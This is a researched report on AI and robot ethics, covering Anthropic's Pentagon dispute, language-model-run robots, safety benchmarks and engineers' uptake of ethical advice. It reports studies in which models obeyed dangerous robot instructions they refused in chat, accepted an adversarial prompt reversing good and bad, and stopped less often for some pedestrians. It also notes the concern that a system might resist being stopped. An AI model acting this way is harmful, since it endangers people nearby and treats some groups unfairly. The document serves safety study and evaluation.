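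The refusal was expensive, although the largest figures are Anthropic's own. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had still risen, but the judge attributed the rise to her March order suspending the measures. As of early December, Anthropic had kept both limits, though its refusal was less than a year old.

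### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Late on the day of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Under the limits OpenAI (2026) named, its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

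OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract clause allowing "all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had rejected. Another clause rules out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so that clause may exclude very little.

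OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models, which it runs only in the cloud with its own safety software and does not install on devices such as drones. This lets OpenAI monitor for misuse, a technical check that Anthropic lacked. But a model in the cloud could still send instructions to a drone over a working data link, so the arrangement makes autonomous attacks harder but not impossible. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge of the deal.

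Some of those competitors' employees sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity. In San Francisco, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Because they were publicly opposing one of their employers' customers, they risked more than the signers of the 2015 letter, though less than Anthropic.

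As with Project Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers. As of September, it expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

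## Robots run by language models (2022–2026)

General-purpose language models of the kind the Pentagon buys can also run robots. Since 2022, researchers have used them to interpret requests, plan tasks and, most recently, move a robot's arms. Most earlier robots either followed rules engineers had written or had learned one narrow job. A robot run by a language model will try to do almost anything someone asks for in ordinary words, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

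### From a sentence to a movement

Google's SayCan (2022) connected a language model to a robot with a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. The language model estimated how much each skill would help with the request. A second model, trained on robot data, estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The robot then carried out the skill with the highest score:

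score = P(skill helps with the request) × P(robot succeeds at the skill)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has spilled a drink. Finding a sponge might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while fetching a mop that the robot can't grip might score 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The robot could use only the skills on the list, so engineers could test every one.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, introduced in 2023, worked without the list. It was an early vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Its developers took a model trained on text and pictures from the web and trained it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. They divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves left, into 256 numbered steps, so the model could produce a movement the way it produces a sentence, one piece at a time.

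Google DeepMind's latest system controls robots with two models, as Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model monitors the room, plans the steps and checks whether each one has worked. A vision-language-action model turns each step into motor commands. When the developers asked a humanoid robot to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walked to the table, picked up the can and put it in the bin.

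Some researchers use an ordinary language model instead of a specialised one, and give it the camera images and a set of commands for moving the robot's arms. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compares nine models used in this way. The models were still too imprecise and inefficient to finish tasks within a practical number of actions, but performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though that is a short period from which to project a trend.

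Arkin could point to the rule in his governor that forbade an attack near a cultural landmark. A vision-language-action model contains no such rule, because its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training. Robots run by these models can also go wrong in many more ways. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the common-sense limits that people rarely state. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A programmer could code either of these limits, but there are too many to code them all.

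### Constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists explained that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English: "how the heck do you program that?" With a language model, a developer can simply put the rules in the prompt. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a set of rules a constitution. An earlier robot constitution was written by hand and covered few unusual situations, so they had AI models generate the rules in four steps:

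1. Take a frame from a video of a robot or person doing everyday tasks.
2. Have one model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and another edit the picture.
3. Have the first model invent situations that fit the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. Have it write rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

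The researchers merged the rules, leaving out any that overlapped or conflicted with earlier ones. They then had a model look for cases where a rule gave the wrong answer and amend the rule. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making a cut, so the model added an exception for minimising harm.

To compare constitutions, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from altered pictures, injury reports from American emergency departments, and ethical dilemmas. The model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable or broke its constitution, and the researchers compared its answers with 1,140 human judgements. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still obey any constitution. These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

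| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is well above the 58.6% for a model without a constitution, but most of the difference comes from the adversary version. In that version, the researchers told the model to reverse good and bad, then asked the model without a constitution directly which was which, so the comparison is uneven. In normal use, the long constitution added about four points, and the two-line rule did slightly better than the long constitution. A long constitution therefore seems most useful as protection when someone has tampered with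 the model.

It also runs to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them, but few people would read or edit one that long. A 32-rule version of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3% and looks like a better choice.

More rules don't guarantee better judgement. In a live video test, the model classified cutting a banana as unacceptable because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no constitution can be perfect, and that a model needs common sense to apply one. They proposed a separate "safety brain", much like Arkin's governor, that would check each command before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build the complete system.

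### Recognising danger and acting on it

The first ASIMOV benchmark mostly tested whether a model could judge an instruction. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures paired with a limit on what the robot could do. They tested leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

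These three identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. But the best models scored only 74% when they had to judge how an action would affect the danger. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, and Claude was 27 points less accurate. The models did worst when they had to respect the limits of a particular robot body, for instance by pointing only to objects that it could safely lift. Their violation rates on this task ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Further training on just 200 examples reduced the violation rate of one of Google's own models to below that of all the others, so some of this weakness is probably easy to fix.

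In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. The result is useful, but the company was testing its own product.

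A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out with a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on harmful requests. The models refused 73% of them as text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. On a real robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials with one method of control and 41% of 252 with another. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

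In *Inspect Robots*, an overlapping team (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gave six models four unsafe instructions on the same type of robot, with 20 trials of each. Four models usually refused to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The other three instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water, and no model refused any of these more than once in 20 trials.

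The doll was the only object in these tests that couldn't explode, catch fire or give anyone an electric shock. The models seem to have reacted more to what looked cruel than to what was dangerous. Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes missed a hazard, sometimes named it without working out the consequences, and sometimes recognised it and went ahead. A constitution would do little when a model misses the hazard, because a rule against starting fires helps only if the model sees that a fire is likely.

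The models refused far less often when they moved from text to a robot, so developers can't assume that a chatbot's safety training will carry over. One could object that these scenes were staged and that a screwdriver in an unplugged toaster is harmless, but that doesn't easily explain such a large drop in refusals.

### Whom the robot serves badly

Hundt and colleagues studied a different failure in work first released in 2024 and published in a robotics journal the next year. They asked several highly rated language models to make the kinds of decisions a robot might make about people, varying details such as race, gender, disability and nationality. They also gave the models dangerous, violent or unlawful free-form instructions. According to the abstract in Civic and Responsible AI's *RAI and Robotics*, models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied"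 people. Models also accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids and to commit sexual predation. These examples show that the failures can happen, but not how often, and the models tested are now old.

In American research, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on human writing and pictures would behave similarly.

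For their first test, they wrote descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They made copies that differed only in a detail such as the pedestrian's gender, religion or disability, then asked four language models whether the car should stop. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral nearly always stopped. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose gender wasn't given, 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. Llama stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of people with any other disability label.

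The result for paralysed pedestrians may be partly due to the odd description, since a model could infer that a paralysed person wasn't about to cross, but this can't explain the result for women. The differences for GPT-4o were only about half a percentage point, though some were statistically significant.

The second test used street photographs. Yoldas and colleagues couldn't find pairs that differed only in who was crossing, so they relied on each model's own labels. They kept the images that a model labelled as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a car that needed to stop. They then asked the model separately whether the car should stop and what sort of person the pedestrian was. Qwen-2.5-VL answered in favour of stopping for 7% of the people it classified as "fair white" and none of those it classified as dark-skinned. Qwen-3-VL did so for 35% of women and 28% of men.

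The models' median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% in scenes they had already classified as requiring a stop. Any car that relied on them would be unfit for the road, even if the models showed no bias. Yoldas and colleagues tested only small models apart from GPT-4o, and they used text and still images rather than cars in use. Their results are a warning to developers but provide little evidence about today's driverless taxis.

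Germany's ban on weighting by personal features had little effect when cars couldn't detect those features. Models that infer gender and religion from a photograph could make the ban matter more, but it applies when every option puts lives at risk, so it may not cover a car that stops less often for some people. One remedy is to remove such details before they reach the driving model. The model-generated descriptions of the street scenes mentioned gender 258 times, although nobody had requested it. On average, the tested models stopped more often when they had no information about the person.

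### The 2025 road map

In September 2023, roboticists, philosophers and social scientists met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss how to make robotics more responsible. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) published the result in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*. They argue that it is a mistake to treat a robot as AI with a body. Many robots, such as some that help people eat, use no AI but can still hurt or humiliate someone.

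Robots also affect people who never chose to use them. A pizza delivery robot shares the pavement with children, pushchairs and people with mobility problems. Its camera may record them, and its presence can feel intrusive even if it records nothing. People tend to respond to something that moves by itself as if it had intentions. Unlike an app, which people can delete if they dislike it, a robot is still in the way after someone switches it off.

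Under the road map, universities should teach engineers about ethics and misuse. Companies should assess risks, train users and be open about what their robots can't do, while governments should keep safety rules up to date. The most concrete proposal is for an independent organisation to check a prototype before anyone uses it in public. It would inspect the robot, test it in normal and abnormal conditions, compare measurements with the specification, and review its circuit diagrams, software, risk assessment and documents. Someone should also be accountable for every later change, including software updates that alter how a vehicle drives.

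This is much more specific than the 2006 roadmap's request for working groups. But a software review works best when engineers can read the rules that produce the behaviour, which they can't do with a large neural network. For robots run by these networks, reviewers would have to rely mainly on tests like ASIMOV and repeat them whenever the developer changed the model. Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover the law and that most of them came from rich Western countries.

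### Do the two fields now study the same problem?

Robot ethicists and existential-risk researchers increasingly study the same models, and some of their methods have merged. Robot constitutions adapt a technique that Anthropic developed for chatbots. Inspect Robots extends the approach of a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies dangerous abilities in advanced models. The first ASIMOV benchmark includes Bostrom's paperclip problem as well as questions about kitchen knives. Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that both fields aim for systems that behave predictably and in line with human values.

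Both also want people to be able to stop a system, but they worry about different obstacles. Existential-risk researchers fear that a capable system might resist. Robot engineers have to make sure that stopping doesn't itself hurt anyone. A humanoid that loses power falls over, so it has to keep balancing after it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that this makes even the safe state depend on software that can fail. Engineers calculate how much distance a machine needs from people with a standard formula:

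S = K·T + C

K is the person's approach speed, T is the time the machine takes to respond and stop, and C is a fixed allowance. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a machine that stops in half a second needs 0.8 metres and one that takes 1.5 seconds needs 2.4 metres, plus the allowance in each case. A humanoid may need longer to stop when it is on one leg, so its designers have to plan for that moment.

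Robots are also subject to product law, which determines whether a particular machine was safe enough to sell and who pays if it wasn't. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so someone hurt by a robot may have a claim against the supplier of its model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to apply the robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which, read literally, would exclude most kitchens. *ARC* (2026) argues that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests a model without certifying a whole robot for a particular site, so a good score doesn't settle whether the robot was safe enough to sell or who is liable.

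Compensation can't repair a permanent loss of human control, so existential-risk researchers concentrate on prevention. They also worry that a system beyond human control would refuse or ignore instructions it ought to follow. The robots that put power banks in water failed in nearly the opposite way, by following instructions they should have refused.

Training robots to rely more on their own judgement could reduce the first danger and increase the second. One compromise is to let a robot decline a task but never an order to stop. Even that rule needs care, because a robot lifting a patient out of bed shouldn't let go when someone shouts "stop".

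## Studies of whether engineers follow ethical recommendations (2016–2026)

Since the early 2000s, robot ethicists have made recommendations such as requiring a robot to always obey an order to stop. Such a rule protects people only if engineers build it into the robot. Most studies of what engineers do with these recommendations date from after 2016. Researchers have interviewed engineers, worked alongside them in laboratories, run an experiment and searched tens of thousands of papers. Most of this research covers what engineers know, think or write, and very little of it examines whether a recommendation was built into a finished machine.

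"Uptake" can mean at least four things. Take the recommendation that robots carry a data recorder:

- Knowing: an engineer has heard of the recommendation.
- Agreeing: she thinks it is right.
- Changing a design: her robot has a recorder because of the recommendation.
- Changing outcomes: investigators use the recording after an accident, and fewer people get hurt as a result.

These steps don't have to happen in order. An engineer can agree with a recommendation but be overruled by her manager. A law can change a design even if the engineers have never heard of the ethicists behind it, as may happen with Germany's ban on weighting people by personal features. Whether engineers know about a recommendation and agree with it is by far the easiest to study, because a questionnaire is enough. Measuring outcomes requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the advice.

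### What carmakers write and what their experts think

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared what academics and companies wrote about the ethics of automated vehicles. They reviewed 238 academic articles and 86 usable documents from 29 of the 66 companies that had permits to test such vehicles in California in June 2020. They looked for the same 21 ethical issues in both sets, and checked their reading of the company documents with a keyword search.

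More than half of the articles mentioned the trolley problem, but none of the company documents described a car choosing whom to hit. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles with nobody inside, came closest when it wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people outside ahead of its contents. The German commission's rule on property sets the same priority, but Nuro gives up little by promising this because it has no passengers to protect.

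More companies discussed safety and cybersecurity in their documents than any other issue. No company addressed fairness or discrimination. Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies "seem to be aware of and engaged in" the ethics of their technology.

These documents are evidence, at most, of what companies knew. Companies wrote them for investors, customers and regulators, as Martinho and colleagues acknowledge, so a paragraph on privacy shows that somebody knew those readers cared about privacy. It is just as hard to interpret a topic's absence. After Mercedes-Benz's trouble in 2016, a company could have thought carefully about crash dilemmas and still decided to publish nothing on them.

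The documents reveal some design choices. Mercedes-Benz and Intel left the final decision with the vehicle when a remote operator disagreed with it, while AutoX let its remote staff overrule the software. The question would be familiar to philosophers who write about meaningful human control, but nothing suggests that their work influenced either choice. Several companies also made avoiding fault their main aim. Intel said its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

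Interviews can show what the people building the cars think, which company documents can't. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *All things equal*, including 33 who had worked directly on automated vehicles and three regulators. The interviewers described two crashes. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill someone on the pavement. The interviewers then changed details, such as adding people or making one of them pregnant, to see what would change each expert's mind.

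Seventeen experts based their arguments on the number of lives at stake, and ten thought that obeying the rules of the road mattered most. Thirteen kept their answers to both cases when the details changed, eight changed both, and eleven wavered without committing themselves. Some reasons were practical, such as one expert's choice to steer towards a single person rather than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict.

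This study measures experts' agreement with general moral principles, not with any published recommendation, and it can't show whether their cars behave as they would like. Some of the experts recruited others, so 17 out of 46 is a poor estimate for the profession. Still, the result suggests that a sizeable group of specialists is inclined towards counting lives, which the German commission tried to keep out of decisions about particular victims.

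Milford and colleagues set aside six experts for giving evasive answers, but some of those answers look quite reasonable. One expert rejected both options and wanted a decision "based on risk distribution" that took several principles into account, which is roughly what the Munich planner does. Another talked about braking before the car reached the boulder. Critics of trolley cases had recommended both approaches for years, so the interviewers may have classed as evasive some of the best evidence that ethical debate and engineering practice had converged.

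### Roboticists in their laboratories

The 2004 Sanremo symposium did not establish how many roboticists thought ethics was not their concern. Fleres, Veling and colleagues (2023) partly answer this question in *Integrative Robo-Ethics*. A philosopher on the team spent more than six months working in British and French robotics laboratories between 2017 and 2018, and later visited two in Italy. He gave a seminar on a 2016 draft report to the European Parliament, which proposed rules for robots and a code of conduct for the engineers who make them. Then 57 participants, from master's students to professors, filled in a questionnaire.

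Only 42% of respondents had heard of the draft report before the seminar, although it was about their own profession. A third said they had faced an ethical dilemma in their work. Sixty-two percent said that several parties shared liability for a robot's behaviour, and 15% assigned more of it to themselves than to others. Forty-seven percent said that social robots posed a real risk to people, and 39% said they did not.

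In their written answers, some participants called ethics irrelevant because today's robots could do so little, or because robots were no more dangerous than cars and smartphones. Others valued it as a way to get users to accept robots. A third group thought it essential, and worried about privacy or about lonely people who might come to prefer a robot's company. Many found the code of conduct too vague. One asked whether "mean no harm" would allow a robot to kill terrorists, and who would decide.

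These results cover whether participants knew about the recommendations and agreed with them. The complaints about vagueness may partly reflect the philosopher's influence, because he had pointed out weaknesses in the draft report before he handed out the questionnaires. The participants' rejection of one proposal also deserves respect, because the ethical advice that engineers ignore is sometimes bad. The draft would have made the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could owe compensation for damage. The overwhelming majority of participants opposed this, and more than 250 jurists, roboticists and other researchers signed an open letter against the proposal.

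Sorenson (2019), in *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, looked more closely at design decisions. She spent five months among engineers in a Danish project to build an industrial robot cell, following the machine through meetings, workshops and factory floors. At first the engineers didn't see what she was looking for. The head of robot development at one institute told her that "nobody here is working on ethics". The engineers repeatedly discussed details such as the colour or type of the lights that show an operator what the machine is doing, but always in terms of function. They didn't think they were making decisions about anyone's working life.

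Sorenson then told the engineers stories about robots that had harmed people's work, and they started to remember stories of their own. At a shipyard, welders had sabotaged a robot because it took over the complicated seams that earned them extra pay. In a metal workshop, employees were still typing in numbers by hand three years after an engineer had automated the task, because setting up a new part was the satisfying bit of the job. The engineers saw that asking the workers beforehand might have prevented both problems.

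Even so, they didn't accept responsibility. The software developers assigned it to the firms that install the robots, the installers to the customer, and the customer to the government. "The man with the money decides," one consultant told her. He would have liked to refuse projects that put people out of work, but he expected a colleague would do them instead.

The engineers in Sorenson's study learned of an ethical problem and mostly agreed that it was one, but they didn't change any designs. Of all these studies, this one most clearly shows the point at which ethical advice stops having an effect, though it covers a single project and relies on one observer.

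Sorenson also belonged to REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), a larger EU-funded project that studied 11 types of robot. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the team carried out 160 interviews across 13 European countries. They found a clear gap between the people who fund and develop robots and the people whom robots affect, some of whom may never touch one. They recommended that robotics projects employ "alignment experts" (unrelated to aligning an AI's goals) to bring in the views of affected people. The team reported that its work had raised awareness among roboticists. This is plausible, but it is the team's own assessment, and greater awareness does not show that roboticists changed their practice.

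### What roboticists leave out of their papers

Civic and Responsible AI's *Critical robotics* summarises a 2021 study in which Martim Brandão analysed technical robotics papers from 1998 to 2019. He looked at the futures used to justify the research and at how often various values and applications appeared. He found that the papers contain implicit judgements about what robots ought to do, and he discusses which visions and values are marginalised. Roboticists who call their work purely technical may therefore still be promoting values without arguing for them.

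The same group later examined the technical reports of teams in the 2024 RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. Many teams reported nothing about fairness or inclusion, and people whom such robots would affect had no part in designing or judging the competition. This evidence is a little closer to design practice because the reports describe working robots, but a team can address fairness or inclusion without reporting it.

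*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to read the full text of nearly 50,000 robotics papers from 2015 to early 2026 and supply a quotation for each of its judgements. More than 92% of the papers didn't mention their broader impact, according to Skuric's *Robotics research should think (and do) more about sustainability!* (2026). About 6% mentioned a social impact and under 1.5% an ecological one. These shares barely changed over the decade, while the number of papers grew from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026.

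The model counted even superficial mentions, so a strict definition is unlikely to explain the low figure, and three other models gave similar overall patterns. But researchers may know about an impact and leave it out because reviewers don't ask for it and space is short. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring impact statements in 2020, and most authors promptly wrote one. A robotics conference could probably reverse the 92% in a single year with the same requirement, so the figure is little evidence of what roboticists think, let alone of what they build.

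The study was also mainly about sustainability, and its categories were social, ecological and sustainability impacts, so it is a poor guide to whether roboticists follow advice on recorders, liability or weapons.

### Software engineers and the code of ethics

The experimental evidence comes from software engineers, who now write much of the software that controls robots. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. Telling people to consider the code had no observed effect on their answers.

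This is the only one of these studies that tests whether advice has an effect. Participants said what they would do but didn't do it, so the study measures something between agreeing with advice and changing a design. The code may have had no effect partly because of its content. If a code tells people to be honest and most of them already mean to be, reading it will change little. Participants also read the code only once, so the study doesn't test a code's effect over years, when a professional body can discipline members under it or an engineer can quote it to her boss.

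More encouragingly, participants who knew of a news story about a similar unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews software research, warns that the sample was very small, and people who follow such news may also be more careful to begin with. Still, Sorenson's engineers had also responded to stories after showing little interest in principles.

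David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied engineers who already had ethical concerns, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses and surveillance. What engineers could do depended partly on whether they could afford to lose their job and what their employer rewarded. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need help building collective power more than help spotting problems. Employees used collective power to end Google's part in Project Maven, but those who tried to use it in 2024 failed.

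The participants had volunteered to talk about ethics at work, so we can't tell from their answers how common such concerns are. But Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, heard about the same obstacles from staff whose job was to bring ethics into their companies' products. These staff struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised launch dates, had trouble expressing ethics in the numbers that managers used, and lost their contacts whenever the company reorganised its teams.

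In *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and others had three corporate teams and one group of activists play a game designed to start discussions about AI ethics. They concluded that such games were unlikely to change products directly, though players might find allies they could work with later. Ethics training that companies buy for their engineers would probably have similar results.

### The history of the event recorder

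Few recommendations in robot ethics have become legal requirements, but the data recorder has, at least for some vehicles. Its history is therefore a good test of whether ethicists were responsible for the requirement.

The Roadmap, and later Murphy and Woods, had called for black boxes in robots. Winfield and Jirotka first proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017, and their *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics* (2018) gave the idea its fullest treatment. The box would continuously record what a robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a particular decision. Each type of robot would have its own industry-wide specification. Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard that sets measurable levels of transparency for different people, including accident investigators.

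Recorders in aircraft and cars have a longer history.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1958 | US regulators require flight recorders on large airliners |
| 1974 | General Motors sells cars whose airbag systems store some crash data |
| 2006 | The Roadmap recommends recorders for robots; the US road-safety agency standardises the data that car recorders store |
| 2012 | California passes a law under which self-driving cars must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision |
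| 2017 | Germany requires cars with automated driving to record when control passes between person and system; Winfield and Jirotka propose the ethical black box |
| 2020 | The UN's Regulation 157 requires a recorder in cars with Level 3 lane-keeping |
| 2021 | The IEEE approves IEEE 7001 |
| 2022 | The EU starts to require crash recorders in new types of ordinary car |

Ethicists probably did not cause the requirement for cars, since carmakers had been storing crash data for three decades before the Roadmap, and California and Germany legislated before IEEE 7001 existed. The ethicists never claimed to have invented the idea. Winfield and Jirotka wrote that people trust airliners partly because accident investigations are robust and publicly visible, and they wanted the same for robots.

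Regulation 157 requires a car to log when the automated driving system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These data show who was driving, which is what an insurer or a prosecutor needs to know first. They wouldn't explain why Uber's software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg. Investigators could work that out only because Uber's test car stored much more data, which developers need for debugging. California's rule on sensor data is closer to the ethical black box, but the rule came five years before that proposal.

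Recorders in self-driving cars were modelled on those in aircraft, but carmakers wanted them mainly because of liability. Martinho and colleagues quote a 2016 BMW report saying that a black box "is required" to settle whether the human or the machine is liable. A manufacturer whose car was behaving properly can use the log to prove it. Ethicists may have helped to make recorders seem a natural part of a self-driving car, but cars would very probably have them anyway.

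The ethicists have a better case with other robots. Fleres and colleagues regard the draft report they used in their seminar as a development of roboethics. In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution based on that report. The resolution called for advanced robots to have a black box that records "the logic that contributed to its decisions". The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, includes a narrower duty. If software that can change its own behaviour carries out a machine's safety functions, the machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

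It is plausible that the Roadmap influenced this regulation through the resolution. But officials who write machine safety rules had their own reasons to want such data, and the similarity of the texts can't show whether those reasons or the Roadmap mattered more.

Winfield's proposal for independent accident investigation has a counterpart in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving automated vehicles without assigning blame. Aviation had also adopted this approach long before. Whether recorders and inspectors will reduce road injuries is still unknown, but the Tempe investigation shows how they could. Investigators used the car's log to find design flaws that other developers could then check for in their own software.

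### Who uses the ethical standards

Winfield and Jirotka described how ethical advice is supposed to reach engineers, with principles leading to standards and standards leading to regulation. By December 2017 Winfield had counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them published that year, but he and Jirotka found little evidence that anyone had put them into practice.

Two standards were meant to help engineers put ethical recommendations into practice. BS 8611, the British guide that incorporated the Principles of Robotics, lists ethical hazards such as deception, addiction, loss of privacy and unemployment. It gives designers a way to assess each hazard and reduce the risk, much as they already do for physical dangers. IEEE 7000, approved in 2021, sets out a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and turning those values into design requirements.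 The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022.

There is little evidence that engineers use these standards. In 2020 Winfield and Katie Winkle applied the approach of BS 8611, which Winfield had helped to write, to RoboTED, a smart teddy bear they had invented for the exercise. The assessment led them to change the bear's design. Much of the published work that applies IEEE 7000 also comes from people involved in creating it, such as the Vienna professor Sarah Spiekermann. These examples show that a willing team can follow the standards, but not that companies do.

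Both standards are probably little used. A company that had paid for an ethical risk assessment would have good reason to advertise it, and hardly any robot maker does. But neither standard appears to have a public register of users, so outsiders can't rule out that companies are applying them without saying so.

Winfield and Jirotka explain that voluntary standards sometimes succeed because of commercial pressure. No law makes a manufacturer adopt the WiFi standard, but a product without it would hardly sell. Governments can create similar pressure by refusing to buy anything that doesn't comply. Ethical standards currently lack this pressure, since a vacuum cleaner assessed under BS 8611 cleans no better and its buyer has probably never heard of the standard. If public hospitals bought only care robots that had passed an ethical risk assessment, manufacturers would quickly have a commercial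 reason to follow BS 8611.

### Why advice has so little effect

Sorenson blames the way people give the advice. She objects to political and regulatory efforts to impose a "philosophical ethics" on engineers. Professional codes require engineers to hold public safety "paramount", which describes an attitude rather than an action. The codes also focus on the lone engineer of good character, usually in a dramatic conflict such as the one before the 1986 Challenger explosion, when managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching the space shuttle. Ordinary design consists of many small decisions that people make together. Sorenson wants ethnographers to bring the values of operators and engineers into those decisions. She argues that engineers already negotiate over practical values such as flexibility, and that a more flexible robot can also help include less experienced workers.

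Her account of the codes is convincing, and the null result of McNamara and colleagues fits it. But the codes she quotes come from engineers' associations, not from philosophers, and roboticists founded robot ethics. The engineers she observed also present a problem for her remedy. They had a researcher in the room with concrete stories about real workers, as she recommends, and still said that the decision belonged to someone else. She could fairly reply that five months of observation is not the same as a lasting role in the project, but the customer would still control the budget.

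The same engineers readily accepted ethical rules imposed by outsiders when the rules concerned physical safety. "If there is something safety-related, we have to change it ..." a software engineer told her. For physical safety they had regulations and the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Engineers seem to follow an external rule when it is specific and the machine can't go on sale without it.

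Much of the advice is vague, as the roboticists in Fleres's study complained. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) makes a similar argument about codes for software. A team that has to keep birds off some land might have to choose between nets, noise and poison, for example, and no general principle will settle that choice. The paper recommends that teams discuss such options as a normal part of development. But vagueness can't fully explain why engineers don't follow advice, because they also neglect precise and familiar safeguards, such as the collision sensors that Murphy and Woods found missing from expensive robots.

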